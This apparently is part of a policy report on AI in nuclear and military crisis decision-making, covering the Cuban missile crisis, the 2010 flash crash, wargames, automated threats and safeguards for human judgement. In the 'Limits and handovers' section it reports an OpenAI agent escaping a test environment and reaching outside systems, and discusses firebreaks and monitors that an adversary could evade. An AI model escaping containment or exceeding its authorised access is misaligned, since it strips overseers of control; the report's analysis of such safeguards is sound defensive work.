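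Over the next few days, his advisers found problems with that option. Air commanders could not promise to destroy every missile. The attack would kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might respond by moving against Berlin. Some advisers compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had suggested a naval blockade on the first evening, and it gained support because it would pressure Khrushchev and still let him turn back. Kennedy chose it on 20 October.

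The argument continued after the blockade began. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Soviet officers on the island had acted without Khrushchev's approval, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack. They had planned to bomb the missile battery responsible if this happened. Kennedy held off. That evening his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

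The Americans did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, or that it had about 40,000 troops, several times the CIA's estimate. They did not learn this during thirteen days of argument, but the argument led Kennedy to choose an option that would do less damage if he was wrong about the facts.

Waiting also had risks. Soviet crews used the time to get their missiles ready to fire, and every extra day was another chance for an accident. A single crisis cannot show that deliberation usually helps. European leaders had about five weeks in the summer of 1914 and still went to war.

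Kennedy had days to deliberate because the missiles in Cuba were not yet ready and Moscow did not know he had found them. Faster software would not necessarily have shortened that time. A system that produced a complete air-strike plan on 16 October would still have left him free to wait, but he would have had the plan when he was most inclined to use it.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The best-documented case of automated systems interacting badly happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timings.

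At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

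A simplified calculation shows why that is dangerous. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *n* times within a minute. One extra sale then adds *n* trades to the volume, and under the 9 per cent rule the algorithm sells 0.09*n* more contracts in the next minute. If *n* is 5, one extra sale leads to 0.45 of a sale, then 0.2, and the effect dies away. If *n* is 12, it leads to 1.08 sales, then 1.17, and selling keeps growing although nobody has a new reason to sell. The tipping point is just above 11. Runaway selling therefore requires both the 9 per cent rule and the rapid trading.

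E-mini prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the official report cited in Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, prices stabilised, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started. The seller's algorithm kept running until 2:51, so the pause ended the fall without anyone correcting the program.

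The pause did not protect every linked market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from their 2:40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. An earlier version of their paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. The traders' programs could make the crash worse without malfunctioning, so testing each program alone might not have revealed the problem.

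### When the other side's machine answers

A similar loop could form between two governments. Suppose each programs its cyber defences to answer an intrusion by disabling one and a half times as many of the attacker's computers as it lost itself. If an accident disabled two computers, the tenth response would disable about 115. At 30 seconds per response, that would take five minutes, leaving officials no opportunity to stop the escalation. The rule would cause the same escalation if officials applied it by hand once a day for ten days, but they would have ten chances to ask whether it was sensible.

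One government could break the loop alone. If it disabled only half as many computers as it lost, each pair of responses would multiply the damage by 0.75 (1.5 times 0.5), and the exchange would die away. Experts reached a related conclusion in a wargame that two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran on encounters between drones and uncrewed ships. According to Breaking Defense (2024), they thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such vehicles even if China refused or agreed and then cheated.

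The market analogy has important limits. Both sides of every E-mini trade used the same exchange, which could pause trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that power over two navies. Exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades afterwards, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters, but an attack tends to provoke retaliation.

Other differences make war less likely to escalate out of control. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, and most armed forces do not connect all their weapons to programs that fire without approval. The comparison is therefore closest for cyber operations, electronic jamming and missile defence, and weakest for a decision to invade.

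Even a small automated clash could mislead leaders. Johnson notes that people tend to see an adversary as more centralised and coordinated than it is. A government whose drone fired under a fixed rule would know that nobody ordered the shot, but its rival might see a deliberate attack, as Kennedy's advisers did when the spy plane was shot down.

In another work, Johnson uses fictional scenarios to show how a low-level fight over Taiwan with AI-enabled weapons might lead to a nuclear exchange. Such scenarios cannot show how likely governments are to escalate in this way.

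### Why a government might strike early

A government could also have days to think, control every weapon itself and still decide to attack because of what its rival's systems might do. Suppose it rates the harm it would suffer from a rival's first strike at 100, and the harm from striking first at 80 because many of the rival's missiles would survive and be used to retaliate. Striking first then looks better only if it thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. If new software can find more of the rival's missiles, the harm from striking first might fall to 50, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

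The rival can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and therefore to attack first. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a phrase that Johnson applies to crises involving AI. Speed makes the fear worse if a rival's system can find missiles and strike them within minutes, because a government that waits for confirmation may lose its weapons.

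AI software could frighten a rival even if it does not work, and a boastful sales presentation could do so as much as a successful test. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a warning from experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation, that faster intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. RAND's own paper adds that deterrence must take account of the capabilities people believe AI has, "whether they exist or not".

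The case for this danger is mostly theoretical. Nobody has launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear power, and Johnson acknowledges that his argument is mainly deductive. The theory also explains why more time to deliberate may not help. A cabinet that wasn't confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack could argue for a week and still conclude that waiting was too dangerous.

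### Two wargames and two different tests

Wargames with human players provide some evidence on these dangers, although the two best-known seem to disagree. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In a CSIS wargame, information about a rival's AI had no significant effect on most of the players' decisions.

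RAND's game was set in a future where China was the leading power in its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make events escalate at machine speed.

They had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The fighting went further and killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve, as a government might put bombers on alert. This is worrying because a player who wants to look determined has to give up some control when it is most useful.

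CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a smaller ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers divided them at random into two groups with the same briefing, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple's AI.

The game had three rounds. Players began by choosing three responses to a crisis from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information options. Purple then hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing Orange personnel and four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region, including against Green's early-warning radars and satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The researchers had scripted all of Purple's moves, so nothing the players did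 could make it de-escalate.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the responses they chose in the first round, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked or how they rated the risk of nuclear war. Players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. But in the last round, those who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know about it chose a more aggressive conventional response. These players called it escalating to de-escalate, and hoped a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know.

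CSIS concludes that people remain central to managing a crisis and that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own". The game cannot support so broad a claim. With 29 players in two groups, it would usually detect only a very large difference, such as 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other making the same choice. More importantly, Purple had AI in both versions, so the experiment tested only the effect of knowing about a rival's AI. The researchers recommend adding a group that faces a rival without AI.

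The games also gave machines different roles. In RAND's game, autonomous systems acted during the conflict and could escalate before people intervened. In CSIS's, the players made every decision themselves, against an opponent that could not react to them. Both results could be right, because RAND's is evidence about interacting systems and CSIS's is evidence about how uncertainty affects human leaders.

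RAND calls its study exploratory, and the result of a single game depends heavily on how its designers expect the machines to behave. The game does show that experienced people can find such escalation plausible and fail to stop it once it starts. Random assignment makes CSIS's comparison between groups more reliable, but its study provides little evidence about machine speed.

Some of the CSIS players' conversations are more useful than the averages. Some players wanted more surveillance of Purple but worried that its automated warning system might classify this as preparation for an attack. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

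### More frightening threats

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated American "dead hand" to ensure retaliation when new weapons left little time to respond. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether an aggressor could use automation to make its nuclear threats more convincing. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

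Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public saw one version, while members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

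| People surveyed | Thought nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed the line | Less willing to cross the line | Thought accidental use more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

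In the 2023 survey of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz stressed that a computer would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later surveys, which made them a harder test. The MPs' answers are the most relevant to government and the most puzzling. Automation made MPs less willing to defend Estonia with missiles and aircraft, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of that estimate when automation was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

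A more credible threat can still make war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the line and Putin has a 40 per cent chance of launching if it does. The chance of nuclear use is 20 per cent. An automated threat might cut the chance that NATO crosses to 41 per cent but raise the chance of a launch after a crossing to 95 per cent. The chance of nuclear use would then be about 39 per cent, before counting false alarms. Automation would make nuclear use less likely only if it cut the chance of crossing to below about 21 per cent.

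Respondents were also told that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to a sceptical enemy, perhaps by revealing details that would help the enemy attack the system. Respondents also answered only once, so they could not reply by automating NATO's weapons too. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, but the cars crash if both drivers do it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they warn that their results could tempt governments to adopt it.

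### How faster software could give leaders more time

AI could help leaders in a crisis without having the authority to launch weapons. If software analyses satellite images in a minute instead of an hour, leaders could have 59 more minutes to think. More accurate warning could also prevent them from reacting to a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz list this among the arguments that automation could be stabilising, and CSIS argues that writers who warn of accidental escalation often overlook how better information can reduce tension.

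The Cuban missile crisis supports part of this argument. Kennedy had time to deliberate because a spy plane found the missiles before they were ready. But the first missiles had arrived about a month earlier, and the United States had restricted its flights over the island for much of that time. Analysts took about a day to identify the sites from the photographs. Earlier flights could have given Kennedy weeks more, while faster analysis might have gained him that day. Software helps most when information arrives faster than people can read it, which happens more often at intelligence agencies now than it did in 1962.

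Faster assessment gives leaders more time to deliberate only if it saves more time than they lose to an earlier deadline. Their time to deliberate is the time until they must act, minus the time needed to assess the situation and carry out the decision. Suppose a government must act within 60 minutes and needs 30 for assessment and 10 for execution, which leaves 20 to deliberate. If software cuts the assessment to 5 minutes, the government has 45 minutes to deliberate. But if a rival uses similar software to attack 25 minutes sooner, deliberation time falls back to 20 minutes, and if the rival can attack 40 minutes sooner, it falls to 5.

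Johnson expects AI to give commanders more time by improving their awareness of the battlefield, but also to take time away by speeding up war. A crisis can become shorter even if neither government wants it to. Each may use the time it saves to prepare an earlier strike because it fears that the other will, even though both would be safer if they used that time to think.

The evidence is limited and mixed. Some CSIS players were willing to slow operations to give diplomacy a chance. In the war against Iran, by contrast, Maven saved hours in preparing target lists, but this did not lead to a check of the school at Minab. Leaders had already decided to fight by then, so the bombing campaign is better evidence of how a busy military uses saved time than of what a cabinet would do on the brink of war. The deadline games with language models add little, since the models did not decide how long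 to think.

### Clocks that move

A better experiment would let two teams of experienced officials play against each other and choose when to act. Some pairs would receive assessments quickly and others slowly, and the researchers would separately vary how accurate the assessments were. This would show whether any calming effect came from extra time or better information. Other pairs would control automated defences that could react to each other, with and without a pause that either team could trigger.

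The researchers would record when each team first had a usable assessment, when it acted, and whether it changed its preferred option in between. If teams with faster assessments argued longer and attacked less, that would strongly support the claim that AI gives people more time to decide. If teams acted sooner although nothing forced them to, the time saved would be helping the crisis escalate. One pair of teams could easily behave unusually, so the experiment would need many repetitions. War on the Rocks has called for wargames of this kind, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical tests.

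Armed forces could learn sooner, from exercises they already hold, whether a new system gives commanders more time to think. Their records should show how long commanders took to decide before and after the system arrived. If the system cut assessment from an hour to ten minutes and the order went out 50 minutes earlier, the commanders had no more time to think than before.

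## Proposals for keeping human judgement real when minutes count

Commanders need more than time. The staff who approved the school at Minab as a target also lacked recent images of it, and an extra hour would have helped only if somebody had spent that hour looking for newer images.

A person's judgement is meaningful when they have enough time to reach a different answer from the machine's, and evidence about the situation as well as the machine's conclusion. They must understand that evidence and how the system tends to fail. They also need the authority to refuse, and must answer for the decision afterwards. A weakness in any of these can undo the others. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data and could have held their fire, but they misread the screen. Petrov correctly judged an alarm to be false and was reprimanded, which would have taught the next officer to pass an alarm on.

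Accountability is the hardest to arrange. *AI In The Line Of Fire* argues that people with authority to engage targets need safeguards that keep them accountable as the ultimate decision-makers. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes reports after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. If the boards blamed only the officer who approved a strike, officers would have another reason to use the machine's advice as an excuse. The boards would therefore also have to question whoever bought the system and set the pace of work. No board is likely to meet after a nuclear war, so accountability for nuclear decisions has to come earlier, through exercises and decisions about which systems to install.

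Governments usually promise to keep a human in the loop, but that promise settles few of these points. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) finds it unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Existing proposals would change the machine's task, the deadline, the information people see, how those people work, or the system itself.

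### Jobs to keep from machines

The simplest proposal is to forbid some uses. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he proposes keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and barring AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war has begun. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also advises against using AI for automated retaliation. Erin Dumbacher, in a Foreign Affairs essay summarised by Dnes.bg, wants people to keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent faults such as hallucination, where a language model produces false statements.

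Physical disconnection means no data link runs from the warning computer to the launch system, so a person has to read the warning and start the launch procedure separately. This stops the warning program from launching anything, however its code behaves, and engineers can confirm that a cable is missing much more easily than they can check a neural network. But it doesn't stop a president who believes a false warning from ordering a launch. War on the Rocks argues that ruling out an AI that takes control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

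A rule that lets systems warn but not recommend would deal with part of that problem. The software could report that two submarines had left port, but people would have to work out the options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses that leave out creative solutions. Jensen and colleagues' test offers some support, since language models sometimes found a cooperative option once they could reject the menu. But people had written that menu, so banning machine-written options would not be enough to prevent the problem.

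The ban's drawbacks depend on who needs the options. Planners write a president's nuclear options long before a crisis, so the president would lose little. An air headquarters would lose more, since people did worse than the best planning software in the Air Force's experiments. AI in routine work draws much less objection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

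A warning can also easily become a recommendation. A president who receives a report putting an adversary's "hostile intent" at 97 per cent has nearly been told what to do. And a ban limited to nuclear systems would miss the tools that feed them, as Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He sees a more immediate danger in someone using a language model for ordinary work, whose output then enters a nuclear assessment without attribution.

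Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The following March, according to Kimball, STRATCOM's commander told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped to analyse vast streams of data. Both statements could be true if the analysis takes place outside the formal procedures, but then a ban on AI in those procedures would not cover the analysis.

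### Moving the deadline

Other proposals would give leaders longer to decide. Gryazin, in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, argues that shrinking warning times leave fewer opportunities to verify information, consult and exercise political judgement. He calls for measures that "deliberately reintroduce time" into nuclear decisions, such as de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state that prevents crews from launching them immediately. For example, a government could store warheads away from their missiles or remove a part that takes hours to put back. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

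A president could also leave the weapons ready but change the rule for using them, for instance by directing that the United States will not retaliate until it has confirmed a nuclear explosion. This would cost almost nothing and take effect immediately, but a frightened president could revoke the rule minutes into a crisis. De-alerting is harder to undo, so it protects the extra time more reliably. Its main drawback is that if one side starts putting its warheads back during a crisis, the other may think an attack is coming and hurry to do the same.

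Waiting also requires a way to send orders after an attack. *On the Precipice* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the American arrangements. Many important command sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, and modern weapons that burrow before exploding threaten even the centre inside Cheyenne Mountain. If the ground sites fail, an officer aboard an E-6B aircraft, with a battle staff of about 20, can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. The crew can launch land-based missiles remotely and trail long wire antennas to communicate with submarines. But the aircraft need air bases, refuelling and safe airspace. The Pentagon has begun a programme to replace the E-4B, an ageing version of the Boeing 747 meant to carry the president and defence secretary.

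These aircraft may do more for a president's judgement than warning software that cuts assessment from four minutes to two. A president who trusts the command system to survive an attack has much less reason to decide before the missiles land.

Rival governments could also agree on pauses. After a clash between uncrewed vessels, for example, both navies might hold their positions for an hour while officers talked. No outside body would impose the pause, as the exchange did when it paused trading in 2010, so each navy would have to trust the other not to use the hour to gain an advantage. A pause is therefore most practical when an hour's delay would do little harm to either side, and it is useless against a missile already in flight.

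### Evidence behind the warning

Leaders who have more time to decide still need information they can examine. Shanahan (2026) says in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the greatest risk may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. In his earlier article, he argued that national security leaders should, at a minimum, require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

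Readers would soon ignore a general label once most reports carried it. Like the note in Pfaff's monograph, it would also fail to show which sentences the AI helped to write. Staff could instead mark each judgement that came from a model, attach the original reports, and show how old the evidence was. At Minab, the most useful warning might have been the date when somebody last compared the target with a satellite image. This record-keeping would be tedious, and busy staff will be tempted to skip it.

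Agahi warns that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important uncertainties. Even when a display includes the uncertainty, a single percentage can hide the assumption that matters most. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, the chance of a real attack was about 1, 10 or 53 per cent, depending on how much the crisis had raised the likelihood of an attack. Showing all three figures and the assumption behind each would be more honest than showing only "10 per cent". The president, who may have spoken to the adversary's leader that morning, could then judge which assumption was most reasonable. However, a frightened president might pick 53 per cent because it matched the fear.

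Independent sensors provide a check only if people can see their readings separately. The Pentagon's planned technology for combining sensor data could hide disagreements between sensors. In June 1980, officers had good reason to doubt the missiles shown on Strategic Air Command's display because displays at different command centres contradicted one another. If every centre had shared one combined picture, the officers would have lost that clue. Keeping separate displays costs money and gives operators more to watch.

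### A human answer before the machine's

Officers who write down their own assessment before they see the machine's have something to compare it with. Psychologists call steps that make people think before they accept an answer "cognitive forcing". In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such steps with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it.

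These steps reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing them only the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Officers might dislike such steps too, and Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to change a system's settings without permission.

Teaching people to slow down may work less well than building the step into the procedure. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught medical students cognitive forcing strategies for diagnosing patients and found that the training did not reduce their errors. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, and neither resembles a warning centre. The aircraft-identification experiments do not provide the missing evidence, because no group in them saw the advice first.

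An early human assessment can also be wrong, like the Vincennes crew's first report of a fighter, and people may defend it because they wrote it down. A short note of what the officer saw, with a rating that is easy to revise, would be safer than a firm conclusion.

A designated dissenter's job is to argue against the prevailing assessment, which makes disagreement less risky for the person who voices it. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Having a dissenter therefore does not guarantee that surprise will be prevented, though one failure does not show that the unit was useless. Colleagues may discount an objection because they know the dissenter had to make one. The role works better with access to the original evidence, because a dissenter who reads only the machine's summary has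 little to add.

Training could prepare people for particular failures. Annett recommends that military education cover how AI affects perception, frames options and speeds up action. Instructors could put a practice attack on a live display, leave an outdated entry in a target database or make a missile count jump on only one screen. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice, which is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that training was the cause. Such exercises may also teach officers to look only for the faults they have practised.

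Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. If Lowther and McGiffin are right that presidents miss the regular exercises, the president may also get the least practice despite having sole authority to launch. Regular training would take hours from a president's schedule, but the importance of the decision justifies the time.

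### Limits and handovers

Some safeguards would work without anyone having to remember them. Shanahan wants clear limits on AI agents, programs that can act across networks with little supervision. The limits would specify what an agent should do and what it must never do, although he expects prohibitions to be much harder to enforce than instructions.

This is a reason to put the limits outside the agent. Gryazin calls for layered "firebreaks" to stop AI tools from reaching data or functions beyond their authorised role. A separate program could check every request against a short list of permitted actions and refuse the rest. Gryazin cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. He thinks it shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though he does not take it as evidence that a language model could break into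 nuclear command. A strict list may also block something useful that nobody anticipated.

According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the network is still working with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a set of more detailed, specific options.

Someone also has to check whether the limits work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authorization. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that a system behaves largely as its designers intended. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems.

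Reviewers could test software on cases unlike its training data, such as an attack that begins with one missile or a crisis between three nuclear powers. They could find failures this way but could not prove that the software would handle a crisis nobody had imagined. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed the model, which would slow its adoption.

Another safeguard is to return control to people when the system encounters unfamiliar conditions. A monitor could compare incoming data with the training data and stop the system from making recommendations if the difference exceeded a limit. An unusual number of submarines at sea might trigger the monitor. But an adversary that disguised an attack as last year's exercise would produce familiar data, and the monitor would let the system keep making recommendations.

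The handover can be dangerous even when the monitor works. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The surprised crew let the aircraft stall, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. An officer who takes over a crisis assessment partway through could be just as unprepared. The same problem affects Annett's proposal to move authority between people and machines as the pace and the risk of escalation change. Officers would have to follow the situation while the machine was in control, so automation would save less labour than intended.

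### Ten minutes, handled twice

An invented example shows how the information and staffing measures might work together. During a naval confrontation, data from an infrared satellite indicate four missiles rising from the sea. An order must reach the land-based missile crews within ten minutes if they are to launch before impact. Reaching the president takes the first four minutes and sending an order takes the last, which leaves the president five minutes to decide.

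| Minute | With a bare recommendation | With the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The screen shows "Attack: 96%. Recommended: Option 2." | The warning officer sees the satellite track and the state of the sensors, and records "low confidence, one satellite". The software's result then appears. |
| 1–4 | The officer reports high confidence. Operators call the president. | Operators call the president. The dissenter checks for practice data, sensor faults and announced missile tests. |
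| 4–5 | The commander reads out the warning and Option 2. | The commander gives both ratings, the evidence behind each and the time when radar should be able to see the missiles. |
| 5–6 | The president asks if the staff are sure. They repeat the 96 per cent. | The dissenter gives the best innocent explanation in 30 seconds. The president asks questions. |
| 6–9 | The software adds radar data to its score without showing the radar result. The president decides. | Radar operators report what they see. The president decides. |
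| 9–10 | Staff send any launch order. | Staff send any launch order. |

In the first version, the 96 per cent figure measures how closely the tracks resemble missiles in the training data, but the president takes it as the chance of an attack. Several people confirm the warning, all reading from the same screen. The president has four minutes to deliberate and learns nothing new in that time.

In the second version, the radar result matters most. Suppose the chance of an attack after the satellite alarm is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example. Radar would detect a real attack 90 per cent of the time and would wrongly confirm 1 per cent of false satellite alarms. If radar detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 per cent. If it detects missiles, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. The other measures are useful largely because they discourage the president from deciding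 before minute 6.

The officer's rating fits easily in the time available because it takes less than a minute and does not delay the call. The dissenter fits if the checks follow a list that staff prepared in advance, and takes only half a minute of the president's time. Showing the age and source of each reading fits if the software records them automatically.

Other measures take too long to carry out in the minutes after an alarm, such as examining the raw infrared images in detail, tracing a language model's summary of the adversary's motives back to the original reports, or writing a new set of options. Shanahan warns that leaders may be unable to check AI's influence on their briefings once a crisis is under way. Staff could do much of this work during the confrontation, before any alarm. This would give the president a better estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, and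 the 10 per cent figure depends on that estimate.

The measures could also do harm. If the attack were real and the officer's "low confidence" made the president hesitate, the land-based missiles might be destroyed before they could launch. If the submarine were closer, the radar result, which is the most valuable check, might arrive after the deadline.

### When the deadline leaves no time

The strongest objection to all these measures is that some attacks would leave no time for judgement, however well the system was designed. Lowther and McGiffin worry about a six-minute hypersonic strike. At the pace of the example, the president would join at minute 4, the briefing would end at minute 5 and sending the order would take the last minute. Skipping the briefing would leave the president one minute to decide, with no explanation of the warning. Lowther and McGiffin propose an automated "dead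 hand" to deal with this problem.

Gryazin's and Kimball's proposals imply the opposite reply, that the posture must change. A missile's flight time is fixed, but the need to retaliate before it lands comes from the government's own plans. If those plans leave no time for judgement, the government can change them so that it no longer depends on launching before it has verified the attack.

The case for waiting rests partly on how bad each mistake would be. If retaliating against a false alarm would be 20 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles in a real attack, launching on warning would be the better choice only when the chance of a real attack was above about 95 per cent. In the ten-minute example, that chance reached only 91 per cent, even with radar confirmation. A president who weighed the two mistakes this way should therefore wait, and so would not need a faster machine.

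The threshold would be lower if the government might also lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. At a ratio of five to one, it would be about 83 per cent, and the confirmed warning would exceed it. The argument for waiting therefore depends partly on submarines that can hide and command posts that can survive an attack. If AI made submarines easy to find, a danger that Shanahan also raises, waiting would become harder to defend just as governments became more tempted to rely on warning software.

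For the United States, the reply is persuasive as long as its submarines remain hard to find and can still receive orders. It is weaker for a state that keeps a few weapons at known sites and could lose them all in one strike. That state would have to disperse or hide its weapons before it could safely wait, and moving them might alarm its rivals or make theft easier. If it were only asked to involve a person in the decision, that person would still have too little time to decide.

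A change of posture cannot help a ship's crew when a missile is seconds away, because the defence is useless if they wait for impact. The captain has to decide beforehand whether to switch on automatic fire, which areas it should cover and when to switch it off. Even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people, as the destruction of the Tornado showed, so the captain may have to accept a greater risk to the ship when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

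## What governments have promised, and which decisions the promises cover

Governments have publicly promised to keep people in control of AI, and nearly all of these promises concern nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The wording of a promise can determine whether it covers only the leader's final choice or also the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

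### Seven states and their wording

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the main texts.

| Who | When | Operative words | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
| US, Britain, France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for a treaty conference |
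| US | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Nuclear Posture Review |
| US and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Accounts of a leaders' meeting |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | National report |
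| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech in Geneva |
| Pakistan | After the UN's 2024 resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Comments to the UN |

None of these is a treaty. They are statements of policy, which a government can rewrite or drop.

The three Western powers made the widest promise, which covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. In 2021, a US commission on AI had recommended that states make a narrower promise, affirming that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

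The Biden administration spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China and got a much narrower one in 2024. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", because the two governments had only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. China went a little further in a November 2025 white paper, which calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. In September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, but two months later the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether either had acted on the 2024 statement.

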